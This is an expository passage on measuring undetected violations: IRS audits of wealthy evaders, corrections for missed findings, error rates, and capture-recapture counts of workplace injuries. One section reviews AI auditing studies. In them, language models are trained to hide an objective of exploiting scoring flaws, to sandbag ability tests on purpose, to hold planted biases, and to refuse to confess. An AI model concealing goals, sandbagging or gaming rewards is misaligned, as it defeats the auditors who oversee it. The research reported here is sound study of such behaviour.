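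Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that concealment costs $50,000 and cuts the risk of getting caught from 20% to 2%, and that anyone caught loses twice the tax evaded. Concealment then reduces the expected loss by 36% of the tax evaded (18 percentage points × 2). That saves $2,880 for someone evading $8,000, which is far less than concealment costs, and $288,000 for someone evading $800,000. Concealment breaks even at about $139,000 of evaded tax.

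The cost of hiding evasion becomes trivial as income grows, so hiding it is worthwhile for the rich as long as they still want to evade tax on a meaningful share of their income. Frequent audits strengthen the incentive to hide, because a method that survives an audit is worth more to someone who expects to be audited. If other regulators measure a detection rate on small, careless violators, it will be too high for large violators with good advisers, and an estimate of total violations that relies on it will be too low.

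### How much was missed, and who disputes it

Since nobody has audited a random sample of rich people thoroughly enough, Guyton and colleagues had to estimate the missing income from assumptions. For offshore accounts, they multiplied the wealth that Americans held in tax havens by the share hidden from the IRS and by a rate of return. Their main estimate is $1,058 billion × 95% × 6%, or about $60 billion of hidden income a year. Their low estimate is less than $30 billion and their high estimate is $165 billion. For private companies, they mostly assumed a rate of under-reporting close to the rate found in the S-corporation audits.

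| | Random audits alone | Low | Main | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offshore wealth assumed | none added | $750 billion | $1,058 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Business income of private companies assumed unreported | none added | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Share of the top 1%'s own income that is unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |

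The additions raise total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but they raise the top 1%'s share of it by 9 to 33 percentage points. So random audits estimated the total much more accurately than they identified who was responsible for it. A regulator that wanted only the total might accept the error, but one that used the results to decide whom to inspect would choose the wrong targets.

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter objected in 2021 that an earlier version of the paper had an "inherent upward bias". The official correction for undetected income multiplied nearly all detected amounts of the same kind by the same factor. But people with very large detected amounts had probably been audited by unusually thorough examiners, who left less undetected. The correction therefore exaggerated what these people were hiding and pushed them up the income ranking.

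Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) defend the paper in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*. They point out an opposite error, in which people who had a lax examiner get too small a correction and rank too low. They see no way to know in advance which error is larger. They also tried Auten and Splinter's alternative, which applies smaller factors to larger findings. It lowered estimated evasion in the top 1%. They concede that the original method might overstate evasion at the very top, but call the new factors ad hoc. They say the critics did not dispute that random audits miss much evasion through private companies and offshore accounts.

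The dispute has narrowed since then but not ended. Using several ways of spreading the correction, the 2025 version puts the top 1%'s share of unreported income between 21.9% and 39.4%. It gives Auten and Splinter's figure as about 18% and suggests that their data leave out offshore and company evasion. The critics were right that the estimates are uncertain, since Guyton and colleagues report that the estimated rate of under-reporting in the top 0.1% changes by about 10 percentage points depending on how they spread the correction. But the comparison with people who disclosed offshore accounts and the S-corporation audits don't use that correction, so the objection doesn't undermine their evidence that examiners missed a large amount of unreported income.

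Later data also support some of the assumptions. Since 2014 foreign banks have had to report Americans' accounts, and researchers used those reports to estimate offshore wealth in havens at about $2 trillion, which is what $1,058 billion would have grown to by 2016 at 8% a year. The top 0.01% held about 33% of this wealth, compared with 36% in the main estimate.

According to both papers, random selection was not at fault. The examiners used the procedures for ordinary audits of individuals, which were not designed for people with dozens of companies, and a targeted audit using the same procedures could have missed the same things. The IRS has since tested this by having its specialists in wealthy taxpayers and its usual examiners independently choose issues to investigate in a sample of returns with incomes above $30 million. According to GAO, the two groups generally chose different issues.

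### Whether random audits are worth their cost

Random audits take examiners away from suspicious returns, which bring in more money, and they put some honest people through a fuller audit than a suspect would normally face.

The burden is smaller than it sounds. Americans file roughly 150 million individual returns a year, so a sample of 14,000 is about one in 10,000. The IRS never contacts the people in the sample with the simplest returns, and the longer audits are mainly of people with income that nobody else reports, a kind of income where errors are common.

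The stronger reply is that random audits improve other audits. The IRS uses the results to update the models that choose returns for ordinary enforcement. A model trained only on returns that already looked suspicious cannot learn that a type of return that looks innocent often misstates the tax owed, because nobody audited returns of that type. It also cannot learn which suspicions are usually wrong, unless the agency keeps auditing people because of them. Better targeting also spares honest taxpayers, and ordinary audits reach far more people than the random sample does. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) recommends that the IRS evaluate the models that select high-income returns, partly to reduce the burden on compliant taxpayers.

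The evidence on rich taxpayers implies a limit to this reply. The models learn only what the random auditors found, so if examiners rarely checked companies' financial records, the audit results are little help in deciding which companies deserve a closer look.

Budget cuts have shrunk the programme. The sample fell from 14,200 returns for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, and has mostly stayed near 4,000 since. All else equal, a cut from 14,000 to 4,000 nearly doubles the margin of error. Estimates for small groups have lost the most precision. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 a year.

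### Choosing audits that both measure and recover

An agency can use the same audits for both measurement and revenue. It can give suspicious returns a higher chance of selection, as long as every return has some chance and the agency knows what that chance is. An audited return that had a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 returns in the estimate, and one that had a 1-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000. The weights work as they do in the stratified sample, except that the chance of selection depends on predicted risk instead of income.

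Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, developed a method of this kind with the IRS. It groups returns by how much extra tax a model predicts an audit would find, samples more heavily from the groups with higher predictions, and weights the results. On IRS data, it recovered about as much tax as the methods they compared it with while keeping the estimate for the whole population unbiased. The estimate is less stable if the model is wrong, because a single unexpected violation among returns with a tiny chance of selection can shift the total a lot.

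GAO describes the IRS's own pilot, which began with returns for 2019. Machine-learning models score each return for the risk of noncompliance and the likely change in tax. The agency then draws two samples. The first is 1,500 returns drawn at random within groups, and every return can be selected. The groups reflect how useful a return might be for training the models on types of noncompliance that are new or that recent audits have not covered. The second is 2,500 of the remaining returns for which the models predict a large change in tax.

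For 2019 the IRS ran both samples alongside 4,000 returns chosen the old way, which allows a fair comparison. But it dropped the old method after that year, before it had the results. GAO found no evaluation plan, no performance targets, and no explanation in the technical documents of how staff had set the risk levels or when they should update the models. The IRS accepted GAO's recommendations. Its officials acknowledged that smaller samples would make the tax gap estimate less certain, and said they were looking for ways to add data from ordinary audits. Those audits focus on suspicious returns, which don't represent the rest, so using them would bring back selection bias unless the agency can correct for how it chose them.

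### A list, a power to compel and an audit that can see

Random audits need a list that includes the violators. Filed returns are a good list, but they leave out people who don't file, so the IRS estimates those people's unpaid tax from other data. It has found no reliable way to do this for companies that don't file, and it makes no estimate for income from illegal activities.

They also need the power to compel records from third parties as well as from the people under audit. In offshore cases, foreign banks held the decisive records. One of the IRS's most effective tools was the "John Doe" summons, a demand for records about people the agency cannot yet name. Guyton and colleagues explain that to use one, the IRS must attest that the violation is widespread and that the agency cannot detect it without a court order.

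Finally, the audit must be able to detect the violation. Before the 2009 tax year, the random audits did not specifically check whether people had reported their foreign accounts, so even repeated audits could record someone with an unreported account as compliant.

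## Correcting for violations that inspectors miss

The IRS first measured how much its random audits missed by using records that its auditors did not have. In 1976 the auditors examined a sample of returns without the slips that banks, employers and other payers file to report whom they paid and how much. The agency then compared the slips with the audit results. Of the unreported income shown on the slips, the auditors had missed $2.28 for every $1.00 they found, according to the IRS.

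The auditors had therefore found $1.00 in every $3.28, a detection rate of about 30%. When auditors found income without the help of slips, the IRS typically multiplied the amount by 3.28 to estimate the true total.

This assumes that auditors miss the same share of income whether or not a slip exists for it. The comparison covered only income with a slip, so it could not test this assumption. Cash payments are harder to trace than bank interest, so 3.28 was probably too low for cash. The method also needs a second, better record of the same cases, which few regulators have.

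### Learning from differences between inspectors

If two inspectors handle similar cases and one finds twice as many violations, the other must be missing some, provided that neither invents any. In the late 1980s, the economist Jonathan Feinstein used this observation to develop a statistical method called detection-controlled estimation, and the IRS paid for a study that applied it to random tax audits. The method requires knowing who did each audit, but not a second record of the violations.

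Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, describes every audit with two equations:

hidden income = effect of the taxpayer's traits + chance (zero if the sum is negative)

share of it found = effect of the examiner and the return + chance (never below 0% or above 100%)

The taxpayer's traits include income, tax rate, marital status and whether the person runs a business or a farm. The second equation contains the examiner's pay grade, the complexity of the return and a separate term for each examiner with at least 15 cases, which captures how much that examiner tends to find.

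A clean audit has two possible explanations, and the model adds their probabilities:

P(clean audit) = P(no violation) + P(violation) × P(not detected)

If 40% of taxpayers hide income and an examiner catches 75% of them, then 60% + 40% × 25% = 70% of audits come back clean, which includes the 60% of taxpayers who are honest and the 10% whom the examiner misses. Similarly, if an audit finds $1,000, the taxpayer may have hidden exactly $1,000, or $2,000 of which the examiner found half, or any other amount above $1,000. The model accounts for these possibilities, and a computer searches for the effects that make the actual audit results most probable.

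Feinstein used 2,267 random audits of 1982 returns and 3,050 of 1985 returns, from four districts. In each year, 43 examiners had enough cases to get their own term in the model. The share of cases in which they found something ranged from 25% to more than 90%. Part of that spread came from differences in the taxpayers they happened to get, which the first equation adjusts for. After this adjustment, examiners still detected, on average, only about 50% of hidden income in both years.

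The resulting multipliers were 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. Feinstein's text gives 90% confidence intervals of ±0.42 and ±0.49, but the results table labels the same numbers as standard errors. If the table is right, the 90% intervals are much wider, from roughly 1.2 to 2.7.

Feinstein's method put the tax gap for 1987 at $83.7 billion. The IRS had estimated $84.9 billion from its 1976 study and some special studies, and Feinstein found the similarity reassuring. Because the two methods had different foundations, their agreement is good evidence that neither was wildly wrong. But both would miss any income that appears on no slip and that no examiner ever finds.

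The model estimated that examiners catch unreported income more easily than overstated deductions, even though overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to catch. Feinstein called this "somewhat troubling" and warned readers to trust the model's comparison between examiners more than its estimates of the absolute level of detection.

The IRS adopted the method for its 2001 tax gap estimate, with four multipliers instead of one.

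| | Returns without business income, total income under $100,000 | Business returns, or total income of $100,000 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier to verify: wages, interest, pensions, capital gains | 2.009 | 2.340 |
| Harder to verify: sole proprietors, farms, partnerships, rents | 4.158 | 3.348 |

Dividing 1 by each multiplier gives detection rates between 24% and 50%. A single multiplier would have overstated the missing wages and understated the missing rents.

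The agency has since stopped using a multiplier. For 2014–2016 it predicted, for each return in the sample, the probability that the examiner had missed something and the likely amount. A computer then drew a random number for each return and added the amount only if the number was no greater than the probability. The agency repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Adding a small expected amount to every return would have given the same total, but would have made almost everyone appear slightly noncompliant. A regulator estimating a noncompliance rate needs to take the same care, because a multiplier for dollars does not measure how many people underreported.

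### What two inspectors can settle

A smaller example shows what this kind of estimate depends on. A regulator assigns cases at random to two inspectors, so that neither gets the worse firms. Inspector A finds violations in 30% of cases and inspector B in 15%. Neither ever flags a compliant firm.

Each inspector's result is the noncompliance rate times that inspector's detection rate. Both inspectors drew from the same pool, so the noncompliance rate is the same for both and cancels when the regulator divides one result by the other. Apart from sampling error, A's detection rate is therefore twice B's. The noncompliance rate must also be at least 30%, because A found that many violators. The results don't determine the exact noncompliance rate or either inspector's detection rate.

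| If A detects | then B detects | and the noncompliance rate is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 60% |
| 30% | 15% | 100% |

Every row produces the same 30% and 15%, however many cases the inspectors check.

To choose a row, the regulator needs an assumption about the better inspector. The simplest is that A misses nothing, which gives a noncompliance rate of 30%. Feinstein did something similar by finding a group of "best" examiners in the data and measuring everybody else against them. The best examiners' detection rate varied between about 75% and over 90% across versions of the model. In the two-inspector example, that range would put the noncompliance rate between 33% and 40%.

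Those rates for the best examiners come from the shape of the curves in the model. Suppose inspectors come in three grades, each one step more experienced than the last, and find violations in 20%, 30% and 36% of similar cases. The shrinking gains suggest that the top grade is nearing the limit of what there is to find, but how near depends on the curve. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, assumes that each step of experience multiplies the odds of detection by the same factor. The only noncompliance rate that then fits is 40%, and the top grade detects 90% of violators. If each step instead removes the same share of the remaining misses, the only rate that fits is 45%, and the top grade detects 80%. Both curves match the three findings exactly.

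*Gains, Claims and Pains* (Cohen, 2007), a statistics thesis on workplace safety enforcement, examines when such a calculation has a unique answer. In a simple model with logistic curves, the answer can be unique if a trait affects only violation or only detection and takes three different values. With exponential curves, no amount of data gives a unique answer, as Feinstein had also warned. Inspectors' records rarely show which curve is right, so a regulator that uses this method should publish its answer under several curves.

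### How the correction nearly doubled a tax estimate

The correction raised the estimate of individual income tax missing from returns in 2014–2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. For sole proprietors, the estimate rose from $34 billion to $80 billion. GAO criticised the IRS for never studying why its examiners apparently miss so much. Officials in the division that employs the examiners had not heard of the method, so nobody was using its results to improve the examiners' training.

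The IRS publishes no margin of error for this figure either, but Feinstein's narrower interval, 1.6 to 2.4, suggests how wide one might be. Multiplying $145 billion by those two values gives a range of about $230 billion to $350 billion.

GAO reports that IRS officials do not know whether the correction is too high or too low. It is too low if some violations escape every examiner. The IRS's *Distribution of Tax Year 2014-2015 Individual Income Tax and Self-Employment Tax Underreporting* (2024) says that the method probably works reasonably well for most kinds of income, but not for offshore accounts or large partnerships, where even top examiners find little. The model's "best" examiner is also only the best of those who do random audits.

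The corrected estimate is too high if examiners sometimes report violations that do not exist. Feinstein's model assumes they never do, and the IRS still assumes that its examiners' findings are correct. An examiner who reports false violations then looks exceptionally good at finding real ones, and the correction raises everyone else's results to match. In the two-inspector example, both inspectors could be catching every violator while A also flags about one compliant firm in six. The true rate would then be 15%, half the supposed minimum of 30%.

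Auditing the same people again with better examiners would test the estimates of what the first examiners missed, but IRS officials told GAO that they cannot audit a taxpayer twice. GAO suggested other checks, such as whether the estimates vary with examiners' experience or stay stable over time. The IRS agreed to do more analysis, but its smaller samples will make that harder because fewer examiners will reach the 15 similar cases that the method typically requires.

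The correction also lowers the share of underreported income and self-employment taxes attributed to taxpayers with true incomes below $50,000, from 29% to 21%, because more of their income is wages, which are easy to check.

### False alarms and rare violations

Once inspectors can be wrong in both directions, the share of subjects they flag has two parts:

found rate = noncompliance rate × detection rate + (1 − noncompliance rate) × false alarm rate

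Solving this for the noncompliance rate gives

noncompliance rate = (found rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If inspectors never flag compliant firms, the noncompliance rate is the share of firms flagged divided by the share of violators that inspectors detect. If they do, the false alarm rate is first subtracted from both. For example, if inspectors flag 35% of firms, detect 80% of violators and wrongly flag 5% of compliant firms, the noncompliance rate is (35 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 40%.

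The formula requires both error rates, and a regulator will know neither exactly. How much this matters depends on how common the violation is, so the table compares a common violation with a rare one. In both columns, the true detection rate is 80% and the true false alarm rate is 5%, but in four of the rows the regulator's estimate of one of these rates is slightly wrong.

| What the regulator believes | Estimate when 40% violate (found rate 35%) | Estimate when 1% violate (found rate 5.75%) |
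| --- | --- | --- |
| Both rates correct | 40% | 1% |
| Detection rate 70% | 46% | 1.2% |
| Detection rate 90% | 35% | 0.9% |
| False alarm rate 4% | 41% | 2.3% |
| False alarm rate 6% | 39% | below zero |

For a common violation, the regulator should worry about the detection rate. For a rare one, a 10-point error in the detection rate hardly matters, but a one-point error in the false alarm rate more than doubles the estimate or produces an impossible value.

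False findings can outnumber true ones when nearly every firm is compliant. Suppose 1% of 10,000 firms are noncompliant, and inspectors catch 80 of the 100 violators but wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 other firms. About six in seven findings are false, and the estimate of noncompliance depends on the small difference between total findings and expected false ones. To measure the 5% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the regulator would have to test its inspectors on about 7,300 firms that it already knows are compliant.

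It usually takes less work to investigate every finding a second time. Reinvestigating 575 firms carefully enough to clear the innocent ones removes the false alarms without estimating their rate. Dividing the 80 confirmed violators by the detection rate then gives the right total, 100. New York's consumer agency declined to fully reinvestigate the 17 potential violations that the state's auditors reported.

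### Planting known violations

A regulator can measure both error rates directly by giving inspectors cases whose true status it already knows. Feinstein suggested a version of this, with outstanding examiners working through a set of reference cases so that the IRS could calibrate the rest. A regulator can also create the cases itself by mixing planted violations with clean files. The share of planted violations that inspectors flag is their detection rate, and the share of clean files they flag is their false alarm rate.

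The results carry over to real inspections only if the planted violations are about as hard to find as real ones, and if suspecting a test does not make inspectors work harder than usual. Both conditions are hard to check because the regulator does not know what the undiscovered violations look like, which is why it is using planted ones.

AI researchers have adopted this method because they can train a model to misbehave and then know exactly what an auditor should find. The planted behaviour need not be illegal, but the arithmetic is the same. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train models. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

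Three out of four teams is a detection rate of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. This rate also applies to only one planted objective. The game included no harmless models, so it can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. One team, working with the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained five models. Two secretly underperformed on ability tests, which is called sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the team could give any model distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the investigators had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In a second round, they could retrain the models to bring out hidden abilities, and they classified two of the five correctly.

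Taken literally, the first round gives a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 100%. The correction formula doesn't work here because it requires inspectors to flag violators more often than innocent subjects. Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate either rate from one team of investigators and ten models, counting a practice game. But a regulator that had tested these investigators only on the sandbaggers would have seen just the 50% detection rate, a modest success.

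*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to employees of one AI company. They trained each behaviour into four models, using a different method for each, to make 56 models in total. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied text for the model under investigation to continue. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer agents would probably do better.

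The detection rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from invented documents that described it, and others from sample conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder or a tougher method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If the same agent found hidden behaviour in 10% of real models, the first rate would imply that about 20% have it and the second about 45%, and nobody knows which type real models resemble.

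Detection rates also differed by behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the agent noticed a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but noticed a model's deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A regulator would need a separate detection rate for each kind of violation.

*AuditBench* also scores generously. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, with no penalty for wrong guesses. It would have made ten guesses about an innocent model too. This scoring is fair for comparing tools, the benchmark's purpose, but a regulator could not use 58% as the detection rate in the formula.

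Planted cases may also be easier to catch than real ones because models with planted violations may be more likely to mention them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases concerning patients' race, gender or age in medical models and had an AI agent look for them. The agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily a model stated its bias. A biased model that never mentions its bias would be harder to catch, so a test made up of models that readily mention theirs would overstate what auditors can do.

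The firmest error rates come from a study of computer code, where hidden tests show whether a program works. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) gave an AI auditor 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones, all written by another AI model. The faulty programs had passed the visible tests, so their faults were subtle. After reading each program eight times, the auditor had flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones.

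With these rates, the denominator of the correction formula is only 14 percentage points, so a one-point change in the share of programs flagged moves the estimate by about seven points. If the auditor flagged 20% of a large collection of programs, the estimated share of faulty ones would be 29%, and if it flagged 21%, the estimate would be 36%. Uncertainty in the rates themselves is a bigger problem, since the detection rate could be as low as 20.0% and the false alarm rate as high as 22.3%.

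The detection rate and the false alarm rate also move together. When Dong added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the detection rate rose by 31 points and the false alarm rate by 21. A regulator that took the detection rate from one version of a check and the false alarm rate from another would get a meaningless estimate.

A second experiment used reports of scientific results with planted errors. A simple program checked whether each number in a report matched its source. It caught all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the underlying files, but none of the 25 in which the report and the files were wrong in the same way. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. If the researcher had planted only one kind of error, the program's detection rate would have been either 100% or zero, depending on the kind.

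Dong also read every flag that the AI auditor had raised on supposedly clean reports and data sets. Some flags were correct, because Dong had accidentally introduced defects while preparing the material. Without this check, Dong would have overestimated the auditor's false alarm rate.

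## Workplace injuries and the use of two overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists. It uses existing records, whereas the corrections in the last section all start from inspections. Researchers have used it repeatedly to estimate workplace injuries. US employers must log serious injuries, so when one is missing from the official figures, the employer has often broken the recording rules, though sometimes the worker just told nobody.

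### From marked fish to matched records

The method was first used on animals, and in the 1890s Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it to estimate the number of plaice in a Danish fjord, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022).

Suppose a biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later the biologist nets 80 fish, and 20 of them are marked. Since a quarter of this catch is marked, probably a quarter of all the fish in the lake are too, which would mean the lake holds about 400 fish.

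Lists work the same way. Let *n1* and *n2* be the number of cases on each list, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the lists are unrelated, list 1 should contain the same share of list 2 as it does of the whole population:

m / n2 = n1 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m

The share n1 / N is also the detection rate of list 1, so the method gives a detection rate for each list as well as a total.

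One of the formula's four assumptions is that the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is neither more nor less likely than other cases to be on the other. If fish learn to avoid nets after one capture, too few marked fish turn up and the estimate is too high. If they come back for the bait, too many turn up and the estimate is too low.

Every case must also have the same chance of being caught. If some are harder to catch, both lists tend to miss them and the estimate is too low. Suppose 1,000 firms break a rule, and each of two lists contains 60% of the 500 conspicuous violators and 10% of the 500 discreet ones. Each list then has 350 names, 185 names are on both, and the formula gives 350 × 350 / 185 ≈ 662 violators. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct total of 500 for each (300 × 300 / 180 and 50 × 50 / 5), but a researcher can do this only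 if they can tell which group each listed firm belongs to.

Researchers must match records correctly across the two lists. If five fish lose their marks, the biologist finds 15 marked fish instead of 20 and estimates 533 fish instead of 400. Finally, the population must be closed, so that both lists draw on the same cases. If half the marked fish swim away and newcomers replace them, the estimate doubles to 800.

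### Six states and Michigan

The US government's annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects data from the injury logs of a sample of employers. State workers' compensation systems, which pay injured workers, keep their own records of claims. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, linked the two sets of records in six states. Their tables cover 1998–2001, though the abstract gives the period as 1998–2002. They counted only injuries that kept someone off work for longer than the state's waiting period for benefits, which was three or seven days. A computer linked 90–95% of the matched cases using details such as name, employer and date of injury, and two people judged the rest.

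In Oregon, 106,585 injuries appeared in the compensation records and 75,978 in the survey (weighted up to the whole state), with 59,499 in both. The formula gives 106,585 × 75,978 / 59,499, or about 136,100 injuries, so the compensation system recorded 78% of them and the survey 56%. About 13,000 injuries, or 10%, were in neither.

The next table shows Boden and Ozonoff's results, adjusted for differences in age, industry, type of injury and similar traits. The adjustment changed the results little. The last column drops the assumption of independence, as explained below.

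| State | In compensation records | In the survey | In either | In either, if the lists are strongly dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 96% | 86% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 97% | 90% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 88% | 68% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 92% | 74% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 84% | 57% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 87% | 67% |

Across the six states, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 appeared in neither. A state that records compensation claims well may still have a poor survey, as Washington does. In Washington and West Virginia, a single public insurer sells all the compensation insurance. Other states collect claims from many insurers, and Boden and Ozonoff suggest, without giving evidence, that some claims may be lost on the way.

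Two years earlier, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues had reached a much lower figure for Michigan in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*. In 1999–2001, the survey found 30,800 of an estimated 95,033 cases a year with more than seven days off work, or 32%. Boden and Ozonoff put the share found by the compensation system in the same study at 66%.

Rosenman and colleagues then applied the 32% to all injuries, including those that caused no absence from work, and concluded that Michigan had 869,034 a year instead of the official 281,567. This assumes that employers leave out minor injuries as often as serious ones. The comparison of long absences cannot test that assumption, so the 95,033 estimate is much more reliable than the 869,034.

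### When the same person fills in both lists

In some workplaces, the person who files the compensation claims also fills in the survey. Some employers wrongly believe that the survey excludes injuries that do not qualify for compensation. An injury that a worker never reports to a supervisor very rarely enters either system. The two lists therefore probably overlap more than independent lists would, in which case the formula underestimates the number of injuries.

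Statisticians express the strength of such a link as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of an injury reaching the compensation system are three times as high if it is in the survey as if it is not. An odds ratio of 1 means independence, and a value below 1 means that the lists tend to avoid each other's cases. The number of hidden cases then follows from

cases on neither list = odds ratio × (cases only on list 1 × cases only on list 2) / cases on both

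An odds ratio of 1 gives the 13,000 hidden injuries in Oregon. An odds ratio of 3 triples that number to 39,000 and raises the total from about 136,000 to 162,000.

The odds ratio can't be estimated from two lists alone, so Boden and Ozonoff could only show what different values would imply. If the odds ratio is 5, as the last column of the table assumes, the survey missed more than 610,000 injuries and the compensation systems missed more than 450,000.

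In *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, a later paper on California, Boden varied the other assumptions too. If the lists were independent, the survey caught between 42.4% and 49.0% of injuries, depending on how Boden sorted companies and treated some disputed claims, and the compensation system caught about 77%. Moving 10% more cases into the matched group raised the survey's share by less than 2 points. An odds ratio of 3 between the lists cut the survey's share by about 9 points, to between 33% and 40%, and the compensation system's share by 14 to 16 points. The 95% confidence interval extended only about 1.3% of the total in either direction, so it greatly understated the uncertainty in the estimate.

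### The statistics bureau on matching and scope

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, received money from Congress to investigate these findings. It reports that estimates of the undercount range from 20% to 70% depending on the method and the state, while other research found a small undercount. Its main objection is that the survey samples single workplaces, but compensation records usually cover a whole firm. If the survey samples one branch of a restaurant chain, claims from the other branches look like injuries the survey missed. Boden and Ozonoff had scaled these claims down by the share of the firm's employees who worked at sampled sites, which assumes that injuries and reporting are alike across sites.

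The two lists also follow different rules. Some states compensate a worker hurt while making lunch, but the survey leaves that injury out. Conversely, the survey can count an injury from horseplay that a state doesn't compensate. In some studies, researchers could use at most about a quarter of the survey's cases.

In *Comparing Injury Data from Administrative and Survey Sources*, two of the bureau's economists, Nestoriak and Pierce, avoided the problem of branches by using a method that didn't require working out which firms the survey had sampled. They took the survey cases that matched a claim and applied the survey's own weights to estimate how many claims would have matched if the survey had covered every employer. For Kentucky in 2005 the estimate was 16,030 of 30,525 claims, so the survey missed the other 14,495. It captured 62.9% of the injuries recorded in either source.

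On Boden's Wisconsin data, the new method put the survey's share of injuries at 73.8%, compared with 70.0% under the old one. The problem with branches therefore accounted for only about 4 points of the 30-point gap in Wisconsin. Both percentages leave out injuries that neither source recorded, so the survey's true share is lower. Nestoriak and Pierce warn that Wisconsin's records on firms were unusually good, and that the result may not hold elsewhere.

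Their monthly figures show how a population can fail to be closed. The survey included 69% of July's injuries but only 55% of December's, probably because employers answer it early in the year, before they have logged the previous year's last injuries.

The research that found a small undercount had mostly compared totals, which can be very misleading. Nestoriak and Pierce cite a study of Minnesota in which the two sources agreed to more than 90%. Boden and Ozonoff's totals for Minnesota are also close, at 117,154 injuries in the survey and 112,251 in the compensation records. But only 75,916 injuries appear in both, so each source missed about a third of the injuries recorded in the other.

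After interviewing employers, the bureau also worried that the two sources are too highly correlated, because some employers apply compensation rules when they fill in their injury logs. The bureau raised this as a flaw in the survey, but it is more evidence of positive dependence between the sources, which means the true undercount is larger than the formula gives.

### Sweden, where workers and employers report separately

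In Sweden, the employer reports an injury to the national work authority, and the worker files an insurance claim online. Because different people fill in the two lists, independence is more plausible than in the United States, but it isn't certain. A worker who doesn't take an injury seriously may tell neither the employer nor the insurer.

Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, linked the authority's and the insurer's lists for 2013. The authority's list had 70,063 injuries and the insurer's had 44,075. Of these, 31,189 were in both lists, so the lists recorded 82,949 different injuries altogether. The formula gives a total of 70,063 × 44,075 / 31,189, or about 99,000 injuries, so about 16,100 were in neither list.

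Kreshpaj and colleagues' own figure is 13,522, and they do not explain the difference. Adjusting for age, sex and country of birth probably doesn't account for it, because they report that their adjusted and unadjusted results agree closely. They seem to have mistakenly multiplied percentages of all injuries, including unreported ones, by the number of reported injuries. They estimate that 22.6% of injuries to workers in the most insecure jobs went unreported, 17.6% in a middle group and 15.0% among workers in secure jobs. Multiplying these percentages by the reported injuries in each group (6,275, 23,179 and 53,495) and adding the results gives 13,522.

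If 15% of all injuries are hidden, the reported ones make up the other 85%, so the hidden number is 15/85 of the reported number, not 15/100. For secure workers, that gives 9,440 hidden injuries instead of 8,024. With this correction, the totals for the three groups add up to about 16,200, which agrees with the simple formula. The correction doesn't change the group percentages or the main finding that under-reporting is about 50% more common among workers in the most insecure jobs.

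Severity mattered even more. An estimated 18.1% of injuries went unreported when the worker had no hospital or specialist care, compared with 3.4% when the worker was admitted to hospital. Serious injuries such as broken legs are difficult to hide even with money, whereas the largest tax violations were the hardest to detect because rich evaders could pay to hide them.

Kreshpaj and colleagues left out the self-employed and companies with fewer than ten workers, because the insurer seldom covers them. The study's estimate of about 16% therefore doesn't include those workers, who may well report a smaller share of their injuries.

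### A check against four registers in Norway

Usually nobody can compare such an estimate with the truth, but Gjertsen and colleagues came close to doing so for deaths from work accidents on land in Norway in 2000–2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both. The formula gives an estimate of 171 × 141 / 98 = 246 deaths.

The two registers together held 214 different deaths, so the estimate of 246 implied 32 more. The researchers then searched the records of the public compensation agency and of private insurers, and found exactly 32 deaths that neither register held. Pairing the inspectorate with the compensation agency instead gave an estimate of 265, which is 8% too high if the true number is 246.

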